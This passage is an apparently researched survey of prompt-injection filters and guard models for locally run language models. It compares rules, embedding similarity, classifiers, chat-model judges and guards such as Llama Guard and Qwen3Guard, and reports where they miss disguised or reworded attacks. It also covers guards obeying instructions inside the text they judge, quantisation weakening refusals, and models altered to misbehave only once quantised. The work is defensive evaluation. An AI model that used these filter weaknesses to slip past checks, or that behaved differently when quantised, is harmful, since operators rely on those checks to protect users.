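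llmshieldr, an experimental package for the R programming language, comes with a more informative test. It scans prompts, retrieved passages and answers, and gives each a risk score between 0 and 1. The default policy has 14 rules and sets its thresholds at 0.40 for redacting text and 0.75 for blocking it. An operator can add a local model, run through Ollama, as a reviewer. If a retrieved passage contains an injection, llmshieldr drops that passage and still passes the user's question to the model.

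llmshieldr's *Evaluation and Evidence* shows the result for each of the package's 21 labelled cases with rules alone. The rules took the expected action in 18 cases (85.7%). They allowed all 6 harmless texts, blocked 8 of 10 malicious ones and redacted 4 of 5 sensitive ones. Both missed attacks used disguised text, and the remaining error was a piece of financial advice that the rules blocked instead of partly redacting. The test did not cover the local reviewer model, so its effect on these cases is unknown.

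The developer calls the collection a starting point and warns against presenting its accuracy as proof of security. llmshieldr also sensibly requires anyone who proposes a new pattern to supply one risky text that triggers it and one ordinary text on the same subject that doesn't. The second requirement would have exposed the problem with "how to synthesize".

### Similarity to known attacks

A similarity filter can catch a reworded attack that shares no phrase with the rule list. It converts the prompt into an embedding, the list of numbers that SafeShield also uses to sort requests by intent, and compares it with the embeddings of known attacks. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

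cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

|a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Two embeddings that point the same way have a cosine of 1, and two at right angles have a cosine of 0.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a known attack has the embedding (4, 3, 0) and a reworded version has (3, 3, 1). The top line is 4×3 + 3×3 + 0×1 = 21. The lengths are 5 and √19 ≈ 4.36, so the cosine is 21 / 21.8 ≈ 0.96. llm-fw blocks requests that score 0.86 or above, so it blocks the reworded attack. Between 0.80 and 0.86, it logs a warning and normally lets the request through.

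A threshold of this kind can also block harmless text that resembles an attack, such as a question about a security report that quotes one. llm-fw reduces the problem by comparing each prompt with harmless examples as well. It acts only if the best match among the attacks beats the best match among the harmless examples by a margin, which is 0.02 by default. The table continues the invented example, with (1, 2, 2) as the harmless comparison:

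| Prompt | Embedding | Cosine with attack | Cosine with harmless example | Result |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Reworded attack | (3, 3, 1) | 0.96 | 0.84 | Blocked |
| Question quoting an attack | (3, 3, 2) | 0.90 | 0.92 | Allowed |
| Recipe request | (1, 1, 3) | 0.42 | 0.90 | Allowed |

Without the margin, llm-fw would block the question in the middle row, which scores above 0.86. The margin helps only if the harmless examples resemble the operator's real traffic. llm-fw's developer set the 0.86 threshold for the embedding model multilingual-e5-small. Scores from other models have a different spread, so anyone who swaps the model needs to choose new thresholds. The project's documentation gives the blocking threshold as 0.86 in one place and 0.85 in another, so an operator should check the running configuration.

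llm-fw can compare an Urdu or Thai prompt with attack examples in English because the embedding model places sentences with the same meaning close together across languages. In the project's test of one injection translated into more than 20 languages, rules and similarity search together caught 21 of 22 cases, with no false alarms on harmless prompts in those languages. The test is good evidence about translation, but because it used only one injection, it provides little evidence about how the filters handle different attacks within any one language.

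A filter can also add up similarity scores over a conversation. *A Bidirectional LLM Firewall*, a project posted on Hugging Face's forum, combines embedding-based scores with CUSUM, a method from industrial quality control. In its usual form, CUSUM keeps a running total, adds each new score minus a fixed allowance, and resets the total to zero if it turns negative. With an allowance of 0.5 and an alarm at 0.25, three messages that each score 0.6, which would not look serious alone, bring the total to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the third sets off the alarm.

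### Small trained classifiers

A classifier learns the difference between harmful and harmless text from labelled examples. Developers usually start from a small pretrained network such as BERT, whose standard version has about 110 million parameters, and train it further on their own labels. The network turns the text into a single number z, and a standard formula turns z into a score between 0 and 1:

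p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A z of 0 gives 0.50 and a z of 2 gives 0.88. The operator decides what to do with each score. In indepth.dev's tutorial, which uses a classifier called toxic-bert, the filter blocks text that scores 0.85 or more, allows text below 0.50 and treats anything in between as uncertain.

A classifier detects only the kind of harm it was trained on. toxic-bert detects abusive language but not prompt injection, so the tutorial adds a second classifier for injection, with lower thresholds of 0.40 and 0.80. If the two classifiers disagree, the more severe verdict applies.

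The tutorial's code also shows how a good classifier can fail because of the program around it. The code passes only the first 512 characters to the classifier, so most of a long email goes unchecked. The Python and TypeScript versions also look for different names for the "injection" label. In the Python version, if the name doesn't match the model's output, the score is 0 and the filter allows everything without reporting an error. An operator can find such a fault by sending one obvious injection through the classifier alone and checking that the score is high.

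Text that differs from the training data is harder to classify. CloneGuard's developers trained a small network, MiniLM, on 6,472 samples and tested it by cross-validation. They split the samples into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. The classifier's recall was 93.7%, four times that of CloneGuard's rules, and its F1 was 94.3%. But cross-validation always tests on samples from the same collection as the training data. On 144 results from agents' tools, drawn from an independent source, the classifier caught every attack but also flagged 43% of the harmless texts.

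CloneGuard's explanation is that attacks look similar in every field, while harmless text varies. A classifier not trained on a certain kind of log file or invoice may mistake it for an attack. In another test, on 185 attacks and 234 harmless samples, the rules and the classifier together detected 80.5% of the attacks. They blocked 3.8% of the harmless samples and put a warning on another 18.4%, which is often enough that users may soon stop reading the warnings.

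For this reason *PromptShield* (2025), a benchmark for prompt injection detectors, compares them at low false positive rates. Its abstract concludes that many existing detectors are not yet suitable for practical use. AIProxyGuard's *Benchmarks* reports that its proxy, a modest filter, caught 53.7% of attacks while blocking 2.0% of harmless prompts. It caught 74.9% of jailbreaks but only 32.7% of prompt injections. Its developers ran the test themselves with an open-source tool. The result is more useful to an operator than Newton's higher figure of 94.3%, because it includes the share of harmless prompts blocked.

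### A local model as judge

A judge is a general-purpose chat model instructed to assess a prompt instead of answering it. llm-fw sends the prompt to a small model in Ollama, phi3 by default, and asks for one word, SAFE or MALICIOUS. The judge is off by default. Turning it on starts a monitoring mode that lets each request through immediately and logs the verdict later, so the judge cannot block requests in this mode. A separate setting makes the request wait for the verdict.

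The developer of AI Context Firewall, another local proxy, tested 11 models in this role and published the results in *Picking the Right Brain for Your AI Firewall*. Each model scored two harmless requests (a joke about programming and the capital of France) and two injections, one of them hidden in an email. The proxy blocked anything that scored 70 or more out of 100. These are some of the results:

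| Model | Harmless prompts allowed | Injections blocked | Time per check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| phi3.5 (3.8 billion parameters) | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0.45 s |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 s |
| Qwen3 (30 billion) | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 4–5 s |
| Gemma 3 (1 billion) | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0.5 s |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 s |

Four prompts are too few to rank the models, but they did expose some mistakes. The 270-million-parameter and 1-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 both blocked the question about France, scoring it 95. The 1-billion-parameter version also answered the request for a joke in its explanation, then scored the request 75. Llama 3.2 correctly described the injection in the email as an attack but scored the email only 20. Qwen3 scored the same email 60, so a slightly lower threshold would have caught it.

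llm-fw's developer ran into the same over-blocking. The project's documentation advises against a setting that makes wide use of the judge, on the grounds that a small generative model blocks too much harmless traffic. Elsewhere the same documentation asserts that a clever attacker can exploit "almost nothing" in a judge because it reasons about the goal of a prompt. Llama 3.2's score of 20 shows why that is too optimistic: a model can produce a sound explanation and still return the wrong number, and the program acts on the number.

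Some faults come from the connection between the judge and the proxy. Several models in the AI Context Firewall test labelled a prompt "safe" and scored it 100, so the developer made the proxy ignore the label and use only the score. Ollama also silently cuts off text beyond its context limit, which was 4,096 tokens by default in this test, so the judge scores only part of a long prompt. The proxy should check the length first, then either block text that is too long or split it into overlapping pieces and use the highest score.

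The developer expects that a classifier trained for the purpose would beat all 11 models on accuracy and respond within milliseconds. The remaining arguments for a judge are that it handles many languages and gives a reason that a person can read when reviewing a blocked prompt. That reason may not match the score, however.

### The order of the checks

Most of these projects run the cheap checks first, since a judge on every request would slow down a laptop badly. In indepth.dev's tutorial, a request goes through these steps:

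1. Rules block known phrases, within microseconds.
2. The classifier blocks, allows or returns "uncertain", within about 5 to 20 milliseconds.
3. A judge decides the uncertain cases, which adds 200 to 800 milliseconds.
4. A rewriter strips embedded instructions and puts a safety reminder in front of the prompt.
5. The main model answers.
6. Rules, a stricter classifier and a few output patterns check the answer.

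The saving depends on the classifier being uncertain about the prompts it would get wrong. The tutorial gives the question of how SQL injection, an attack on databases, works as an example of a prompt that needs a judge, since a researcher and a criminal would word it identically. But the question contains no abusive language, so toxic-bert would probably score it far below 0.50 and allow it without sending it to the judge. When llm-fw waits for the judge, it avoids this problem by sending on every prompt that passed the earlier checks, but this delays every harmless request and causes more false alarms.

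indepth.dev describes the pipeline as working software and "not a toy demo". It gives speeds and thresholds for the rules and the toxicity classifier, but no recall or false positive rate for either. Its remark that a judge might flag the same jailbreak only 7 times out of 10 illustrates the problem of random output and is not a measurement.

A Python prototype in the repository synthetic-life-charter has checks designed to constrain each other. A pattern filter screens the prompt, a decision layer scores the risk and chooses a response, and an integrity check compares that decision with the expected behaviour. The developer described the prototype in a post to LessWrong, a forum where AI safety is often discussed, but the site automatically rejected the post.

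The post reports 73 tests and two main results. First, removing any one of the three layers caused the system to fail, and the type of failure depended on which layer was missing. Second, with all three running, the system moved towards refusal as a simulated attacker became more insistent over several messages. The developer also deliberately made the decision layer fail during an attack, and the integrity check still forced a refusal. This test is valuable because agent programs often fail open.

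The finding that every layer is necessary is less convincing. If a developer writes tests that exercise each layer, removing any layer will cause failures. But SafeShield stopped the HarmBench attacks just as well without its output check. The LessWrong post reports neither recall nor results on harmless conversations. Without those, readers can't tell a system that becomes stricter under attack from one that refuses most long conversations.

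### llm-fw on familiar and unfamiliar attacks

llm-fw's scorecard of 5 July 2026 shows a perfect result. With rules and similarity search alone, the proxy caught all 110 attacks and blocked none of 78 harmless prompts, some of which were about security and therefore easy to mistake for attacks. The median delay was 95 milliseconds, despite a promise at the top of the project's page that clean traffic passes with no added latency.

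The developer also used this collection to tune the filter, and the documentation calls the scorecard self-tuned. The scorecard works well as a regression test. The project reruns it after every code change, and the change fails if recall drops below 70% or the false positive rate exceeds 2%. It cannot show how well the filter detects new attacks, and some of the collection's 16 categories contain only two or three prompts.

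The main page of llm-fw gives no detection rates for attacks that played no part in the tuning, which are in a separate benchmark document. It says that adding the trained classifier "roughly doubles" the recall of rules and similarity search on these attacks, with almost no extra false positives. Rules and similarity search alone must therefore have caught at most about half of them, although the same page reports that they caught all 110 of the familiar attacks. The classifier adds 150 to 270 milliseconds per prompt on an ordinary processor and is off by default, so users who keep the default settings get the weaker version.

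Without the exact rates, we can't tell whether llm-fw's drop was larger than llm-trust-guard's, which was from 96.9% to 8.7%. Even exact rates wouldn't show which filter is better, because the two projects used different attacks. llm-fw's developer deserves credit for running the held-out test and recommending the classifier based on the result.

### Shared choices and shared gaps

llm-fw and llmshieldr both treat text from outside with more suspicion than text from the user. llm-fw multiplies the score when attack phrases appear only inside a retrieved document, since a document has no business giving the model orders. It also lets the operator set stricter thresholds for documents and tool results. When a user reports a false alarm, llm-fw stores a fingerprint of the cleaned prompt and only logs a warning the next time that prompt arrives. It never does this for documents or tool results.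 The method is safe because it leaves every threshold alone, but it helps only with exact repeats, and a prompt with one word changed will be blocked again.

Checks on the model's answer are much less developed than checks on the prompt. llm-fw has an optional output classifier that detects refusals, on the assumption that a refusal means a harmful prompt got past the earlier checks. In blocking mode, it withholds those refusals but does not stop answers in which the model complied. A separate pattern check looks for harmful instructions in answers but only records them, so an operator worried about what a local model might say to a child or a customer gets little protection from either check.

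Developers also tend to report software test results instead of detection rates. Sentinel Protocol has 81 checks and passes all 567 of its tests, which shows that the code does what its developer intended, but its article gives no figure for the share of attacks caught. The developer says that the strictest profile, with all 81 checks set to block, kept stopping their own test requests, and that they then added two milder profiles.

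Developers can also make any filter look better by choosing a new threshold for each test collection. Constellation Network, which sells a detector, describes a stricter procedure in its *Gate AI Prompt Injection Benchmark*. The company chose a single threshold that kept false positives at or below 1% and applied it to 16 public collections with 12,111 samples in total. None of the hobby projects here reports a test as broad, though the data are public and a small filter could process them on a laptop.

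Few of the results come with enough detail for someone else to repeat them. Someone who replied to the Bidirectional LLM Firewall's developer asked for the exact code version, a fingerprint of the test data, the model version, the prompt template, the scoring settings and the outcome for every sample. llmshieldr comes closest to providing this, since its 21 cases and their results are public, and anyone with R can rerun them in a few seconds.

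llm-trust-guard's developer drew a more radical conclusion from the 8.7%. Only 4 of the package's 31 guards try to recognise attacks. The other 27 limit what the application can do, for example by capping its spending or restricting the order in which it may use its tools, and those limits apply whether or not the filter has noticed anything wrong.

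## Guard models: language models trained to judge prompts and responses

A *guard model* is a language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are open-weight guard models that an operator can run locally. AI Context Firewall's developer got mixed results from using ordinary chat models, which had not been trained for this work, as judges.

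Guard models differ mainly in where their definition of harm comes from. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard are trained on a fixed list of harms, while gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy that the operator writes and sends with each text.

### How a guard model learns and answers

A guard's developer starts from an existing language model and trains it further on labelled examples. Each example contains instructions, a text to judge and the correct label. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce this quantity:

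loss = −log P(correct label | instructions, text)

The loss is 0.11 if the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and 1.61 if it gives it 0.2, so confident mistakes change the parameters most.

Collecting the examples is much of the work. Qwen (2025), the Alibaba team behind Qwen3Guard, used more than 1.19 million prompts and responses. Language models generated many of the prompts from a few samples of each harm. The team also paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of the same form, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake. The pairs teach the guard not to mistake the phrase "how to make" for a warning sign, as indepth.dev's rule does with "how to synthesize". Models with safety training rarely write harmful answers, so the team took those from models without it. Several larger Qwen models then voted on the labels, and the resulting labels matched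 a set of human labels with an F1 above 0.9. Because Qwen3Guard learned largely from other models' judgements, it may share their mistakes.

A program queries a guard model by inserting the text into the template used in training and reading the model's short verdict. Llama Guard 3 outputs "safe", or "unsafe" with a category code such as S1 on a second line, according to *Ollama model llama-guard3:8b*, a thread on the B4X programming forum. A code sample in that thread, written by ChatGPT, checks whether the output starts with "SAFE" in capitals, so it will block every message if the guard outputs its verdict in lowercase, as trained.

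The guard's verdict is the token with the highest probability, but an operator whose software can read the probabilities can set a different threshold. Suppose a guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.24 and "safe" 0.56. The score for "unsafe" is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.56) = 0.30. The guard would answer "safe", but an operator with a threshold of 0.25 would block the text.

Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for text whose harmfulness depends on the context. To find such text, the team split the training data in two and trained a strict and a lenient model on each half. Each pair then labelled the half it had not been trained on, and the team marked a text as controversial if the two models disagreed. The operator can block these texts (strict mode) or allow them (loose mode). Qwen3Guard judges whole prompts and responses, and a related model, Qwen3Guard-Stream, judges a response token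 by token as it appears.

### Guards that read the operator's policy

Changing a guard's fixed list of categories usually means retraining it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a guard that takes a written policy and a text and returns its reasoning followed by a verdict. A gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating without first collecting thousands of labelled posts.

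gpt-oss-safeguard comes from an internal OpenAI tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its verdict under a policy matched that of human experts. The company can now change a policy in less time than it would take to retrain a classifier, and it often starts a new product with a strict policy and adjusts it later. The cost is high: in some recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of all the computing power used. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and sends Safety Reasoner only the text they select.

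The open version, gpt-oss-safeguard, comes in sizes of 20 and 120 billion parameters. In a test in OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the smaller model was given several policies at once and judged 43.6% of texts correctly under all of them. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, and the general-purpose gpt-oss-20b scored 32.1%. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

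The written reasoning helps an operator find unclear wording in a policy, but it can include invented content or rules that are not in the policy. The guard can also follow instructions in the text it is judging. OpenAI tested this kind of weakness in chats where users tried to make the model output a phrase its system message forbade. The 20-billion-parameter guard resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the gpt-oss model it was built from.

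### One borderline prompt

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, made in partnership with NVIDIA, includes the full policy that the company wrote for gpt-oss-safeguard. One of its examples is the request "Write a steamy romance scene between two consenting adults." Whether a guard should block this request depends on who is asking and where.

Qwen3Guard's definition of sexual content covers "any sexual imagery, references, or descriptions featuring individuals", so the guard may flag the request. Suppose it labels the request "controversial" and names that category. In strict mode the program blocks the request, which suits a homework helper. In loose mode the program allows it, which suits a tool for novelists, but also allows every controversial request about weapons or hatred. The operator of the novelists' tool can avoid this by having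 the program check the category too and allow controversial text only when it is sexual. Llama Guard is less adjustable in this way because it has only two verdicts.

With gpt-oss-safeguard, the program sends the policy as the system message and the request as the user's message. Artificial Analysis' policy forbids sexual content that is exploitative, non-consensual or involves minors. It exempts fiction and lists this request as an example of safe content, so the guard should allow it. For the homework helper, the operator would add a ban on sexual content and change the example's label from 0 to 1. The new rule would apply from the next request, without retraining.

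The operator is then responsible for whatever the policy leaves open. If a user asks for the same scene about two living politicians, the exemption for fiction is a reason to allow it and the ban on non-consensual content is a reason to block it. The guard's decision might change if the operator reworded a sentence of the policy. An example of this case in the policy would help more than a longer definition.

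### Fourteen guards on 79,331 samples

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open guards on 79,331 English samples from four public collections. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had the highest recall, catching 83.97% of the unsafe samples. The 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 missed 67% of them, and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard missed 75%. Across all 14 guards, size had no clear relation to recall.

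The table shows some of the results. The false positive rates follow from the published recall, precision and sample counts.

| Guard | Parameters | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" blocked | 4 billion | 84.0% | 46.0% | 0.76 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 8 billion | 77.3% | 31.2% | 0.76 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 73.8% | 33.2% | 0.73 |
| Granite Guardian | 8 billion | 68.8% | 25.1% | 0.73 |
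| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" allowed | 4 billion | 46.8% | 6.9% | 0.61 |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 45.5% | 11.9% | 0.59 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 33.3% | 11.0% | 0.47 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 24.9% | 7.2% | 0.38 |

Harsh and colleagues rank the guards by recall because they consider a missed harm worse than a false alarm. Qwen3Guard came first, but it blocked nearly half of the safe samples. The ranking also counts its "controversial" verdicts as unsafe. If they count as safe, Qwen3Guard drops to tenth but still catches nearly twice as many harmful samples as gpt-oss-safeguard, with about the same false positive rate.

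The 46% is a poor guide to ordinary traffic, because most of the safe samples were not clearly harmless. All the safe samples, and 73% of the unsafe ones, came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text scored for toxicity by an automatic tool called Perspective API. Harsh and colleagues labelled a sample unsafe if its score was above 0.5. Of the 35,938 samples below that threshold, 28,459 (nearly four in five) were close to it, with scores above 0.3. The scores also average each prompt with its continuation, but the guards were tested only on the prompts, so some labels may depend on text the guards never received.

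The comparison mainly measures how closely each guard's verdicts on hostile language match Perspective's. Llama Guard 4 wasn't built for that task. Its list of 14 hazards doesn't include swearing, and it caught 12% of the profanity samples but 81% of the violent ones. On 154 forbidden requests from the StrongREJECT collection, the order reverses, with Llama Guard 4 catching 93%, gpt-oss-safeguard 83% and Qwen3Guard only 55%. An operator more worried about dangerous instructions than insults would choose differently based on those results, though 154 requests is a small sample.

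### How the definition of harm changes the ranking

Other guards rank first in other comparisons. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that IBM's Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places on GuardBench, a set of 40 datasets assembled by researchers at the European Commission. A later Granite Guardian model ranked fifth by recall in the 14-guard comparison.

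The ranking of guards differs even more on privacy law. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guards on queries that conflict with the GDPR. Llama Guard 2 caught 60% of them, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 caught 21%, and Llama Guard 4 caught 12%. The published version of the study, *PolyGuard*, concludes that newer guards cover more kinds of risk but may get worse at common ones. An operator who upgrades a guard should therefore retest it on the harms that matter in their own deployment.

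Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, came close to isolating the effect of the definition. They relabelled 32,460 samples from nine collections under one list of 15 harms. Three language models proposed labels, and people decided the 12,327 cases where the models disagreed. Mo and colleagues then tested guards before and after retraining them on part of this data:

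| Guard | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 70.0% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3Guard (4 billion) | 77.0% | 89.2% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 63.7% | 88.6% |

Retraining shrank the gap between these guards from 13 percentage points to one, so most of the difference came from what their developers had trained them to classify as harmful rather than from the underlying models. But the retrained guards had also adapted to the style of the seven collections used in training. On the two collections that Mo and colleagues had held back, Qwen3Guard's F1 was only 0.46, compared with 0.66 for Llama Guard 3. Retraining a guard on one's own definition of harm works well for text similar to the training data, but the benefit may not carry over to new sources.

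A guard model can also miss harmful content because its policy lists too few kinds of harm. In *Safety-Flag*, a July 2026 comparison with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, Hu found that ShieldGemma, whose standard policy covers only four kinds of harm, missed 50.2% of the harmful items, while Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5%. However, all four guards in the test raised fewer false alarms than the average of six general-purpose models. One of the general-purpose models, Llama 3.1, flagged 85% of the harmless items, which is another reason not to use an untested chat model as a judge.

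The policy has a similar effect on gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI reports that the 20-billion-parameter version, given a short handwritten policy, gets an F1 of 0.80 on ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts. Harsh and colleagues wrote policies for their own harm categories and got an F1 of 0.38 on their data. The data sets also differ, so the policies explain at most part of the gap. Still, a score for this kind of guard means little without the policy used, so it is useful that Artificial Analysis published its policy.

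### Choosing between strict and loose

In Qwen's own tests, which mode scored higher depended on the dataset. On Aegis, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 0.91 in strict mode and 0.76 in loose mode. Loose mode scored higher on ToxicChat, at 0.83 compared with 0.70, because the people who labelled that dataset were more tolerant.

Qwen reports an average F1 of 0.893 for Qwen3Guard on seven English prompt collections, compared with 0.858 for WildGuard. That average uses whichever mode, strict or loose, scored better on each collection. With one mode throughout, Qwen3Guard averages 0.856 (strict) or 0.862 (loose), about the same as WildGuard. An operator has to choose a mode before knowing the right answers, so the single-mode averages are the fairer guide.

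The rankings also depend on the threshold used to label samples. Qwen3Guard would have ranked first of the 14 by F1 if Harsh and colleagues had called samples unsafe above a toxicity score of 0.4, but tenth if they had used 0.7. The stability they report is in recall, where Qwen3Guard ranks first at both thresholds.

Hu gives a formula for the average cost of a guard's errors, which can help an operator choose:

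cost = (1 − π) × false positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the share of traffic that is harmful, and λ is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. In the 14-guard comparison, strict mode has a false positive rate of 46.0% and a miss rate of 16.0%, while loose mode has 6.9% and 53.3%. At these rates, if half the traffic is harmful, strict mode is the better choice once a miss is slightly worse than a false alarm. If one prompt in a hundred is harmful, a miss has to be about 104 times as bad. That could be true for a service used by children but is unlikely for a tool that summarises meetings. An operator should redo the calculation with rates from local traffic, since harmless prompts there will probably cause far fewer false alarms.

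### Fitting a guard beside the main model

A local guard competes with the main model for memory. These are approximate sizes for the weights of several guards:

| Guard | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LiteLMGuard | 15 million | 0.03 GB | under 0.01 GB |
| COGNIT-Guard's main model | 322 million | 0.6 GB | 0.2 GB |
| Qwen3Guard, smallest | 0.6 billion | 1.2 GB | 0.3 GB |
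| Qwen3Guard, middle | 4 billion | 8 GB | 2 GB |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 24 GB | 6 GB |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller | 20 billion | 40 GB | 10 GB |

Actual files are often somewhat larger because developers keep some parts at higher precision. The runtime also needs memory for each conversation. On a laptop with 16 GB, an 8-billion-parameter chat model at 4 bits and a Llama Guard 3 of the same size together take 8 GB, which leaves enough for other programs. With gpt-oss-safeguard in place of Llama Guard, the total is at least 14 GB, which leaves too little for the laptop to run well.

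If the two models don't fit in memory together, the runtime has to swap them. The B4X thread describes how Ollama does this. After the guard checks the prompt, Ollama replaces it with the chat model, then reloads the guard to check the answer. Each exchange takes two loads. If each model is 4 GB and the disk reads 2 GB per second, the swaps add about four seconds. On a slow disk, they could add more than half a minute. Skipping the output check doesn't save a swap, because the guard still has to be reloaded for the next prompt. Unloading the chat model also discards its processed copy of the conversation, so it has to process the conversation again after it is reloaded.

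The thread suggests running the guard on a second computer. Someone with a graphics card could instead keep the chat model on the card and a small guard in ordinary memory. A guard with 0.6 billion parameters avoids the problem on most machines. In Qwen's tests on English prompts, the smallest Qwen3Guard scored only about one F1 point below the 4-billion-parameter version.

The time a guard takes depends on how many tokens it generates. A typical model has to read all its weights from memory for every token. If a laptop's memory delivers 50 GB per second, a 4 GB guard can generate at most about 12 tokens per second. At that speed, a three-token verdict takes a quarter of a second, plus the time needed to process the prompt, while 300 tokens of reasoning would take 25 seconds. gpt-oss-safeguard uses only part of its weights for each token, so it is faster than its size suggests, and the operator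 can set it to reason less, but it is still a poor choice for checking every message on a laptop. Artificial Analysis timed the guards on data-centre graphics cards, so its results don't show how fast they would run on home computers.

### Two small guards

*COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) reduces the work by checking prompts in two stages. First, a simple classifier based on word frequencies judges the prompt on an ordinary processor. If its confidence is at least 0.70, its decision stands. Otherwise the prompt goes to a model with 322 million parameters, which outputs a probability in one pass without generating text.

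In a live test, the first stage settled 123 of 130 prompts without the second model, and the average check took 42 milliseconds. The second model alone took 22 milliseconds, so adding the first stage made checks slower. But the second model ran on a Huawei Ascend 910C, a data-centre accelerator, where the first stage's benefit is to free the chip for other work. The second model would run more slowly on a laptop, where a first stage that settles 95% of prompts could save time.

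COGNIT-Guard also shows that specialised training can reduce wrongful blocking but lower accuracy on general questions. Chen built it for Chinese legal and compliance questions, which often mention crimes for good reasons. The training cut the number of harmless questions the second model blocked from 85 of 238 (36%) to one, but its accuracy on 2,100 general safety questions fell from 60.3% to 56.8%. When Chen mixed general examples back into the training, accuracy on those questions rose to at least 64%, with no loss on the legal ones. An operator who retrains a guard on local data should also include general examples.

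*LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) is smaller still and runs on phones. It is a 15-million-parameter network trained to decide whether a model should answer a prompt. On three Android phones, each check took 100 to 160 milliseconds, with an average of about 135.

LiteLMGuard blocked 94% of the prompts in two outside collections that contain only harmful prompts, so this figure measures recall. The evidence on harmless prompts comes from its developers' own data set, where it wrongly blocked 2.9% of them. GPT-4o helped create that data set, and real users' questions may be harder to classify.

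### How quantisation can weaken refusals

Nakka and colleagues built their filter because the models that fit on a phone are usually quantised. At 4 bits, each parameter can take only one of the 16 values available to its group. If those values are 0.1 apart, a parameter of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Each rounding error is small, but billions of them together slightly change the probability of every token.

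A refusal can depend on a narrow margin. Suppose a model responding to a harmful prompt gives the start of a refusal a score of 2.1 and the start of a helpful answer 2.0, so it refuses. A shift of 0.2 is enough to reverse the order, and the model then continues the answer it has started. Its score on a general ability test may barely change, since most of the test's questions have clearer margins. This would explain how a quantised model can keep nearly all its ability, as one study cited by Nakka and colleagues found, and still become less safe. They also cite a 2024 study by Hong and colleagues in which Llama 2 and Vicuna became less robust to attacks at low precision.

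Nakka and colleagues gave 170 harmful instructions to seven quantised models running on phones. Phi-2, RedPajama and InternLM-2.5 gave unsafe answers to more than 80% of them, without any jailbreak. When LiteLMGuard screened the prompts first, the number of unsafe answers from all seven models fell by at least 87% on average. For one of the two known jailbreak techniques tested, no unsafe answers remained.

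These results show that a tiny filter can protect a weak model. The tests compared quantised models with and without the filter, so they don't show how much of the weakness came from quantisation. Some of the models may have rarely refused requests even before quantisation. Microsoft, for example, released Phi-2 without the training on human feedback that usually teaches a model to refuse.

Researchers have also shown that someone can publish a model deliberately altered to behave well at full precision but badly once quantised. Operators should therefore test the exact file they will run, rather than rely on the developer's results for the original. They should also test a quantised guard, because its scores may shift enough to need a new threshold.

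### Languages other than English

A guard that works well in English can fail almost completely in another language. Qwen tested several on RTP-LX, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts in many languages. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Guard | English | Chinese | Arabic | Average of 30 less common languages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WildGuard (7 billion parameters) | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
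| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3Guard (4 billion), strict | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3Guard (4 billion), loose | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

WildGuard has the best English score in the table and the worst Arabic score. Llama Guard 3's scores are similar across languages, but all are low. Qwen3Guard's score drops far more outside English in loose mode than in strict mode, so an operator who chose loose mode after testing in English could get much less protection in Arabic.

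A guard that supports a language may still misunderstand how people use it in a particular country. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) give the example of *xífù*, which commonly means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan but often "wife" in other Mandarin-speaking places. They found that existing guards also had trouble with Taiwanese political terms, internet slang and sentences that mix Mandarin with Taiwanese Hokkien.

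Three researchers at the Taiwanese company Chunghwa Telecom retrained Llama Guard 3 on 16,267 local prompts from a chatbot and a discussion forum. They chose the 8-billion-parameter version because it runs on an inexpensive graphics card with 16 GB of memory. The retrained model's F1 score was 0.289 higher than the original's. Its false positive rate was 0.2%, which is 94.9% lower than the strongest rival's rate of about 3.9%.

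The 0.2% is probably optimistic. Chu and colleagues took their harmless examples from text that automatic tools had already scored as low in toxicity, so the set has few of the difficult harmless prompts that cause false alarms. Nearly half the unsafe examples came from a language model with its refusals removed, though people checked each one. The project is still encouraging for smaller language communities, since its training set was about 1% the size of Qwen3Guard's.

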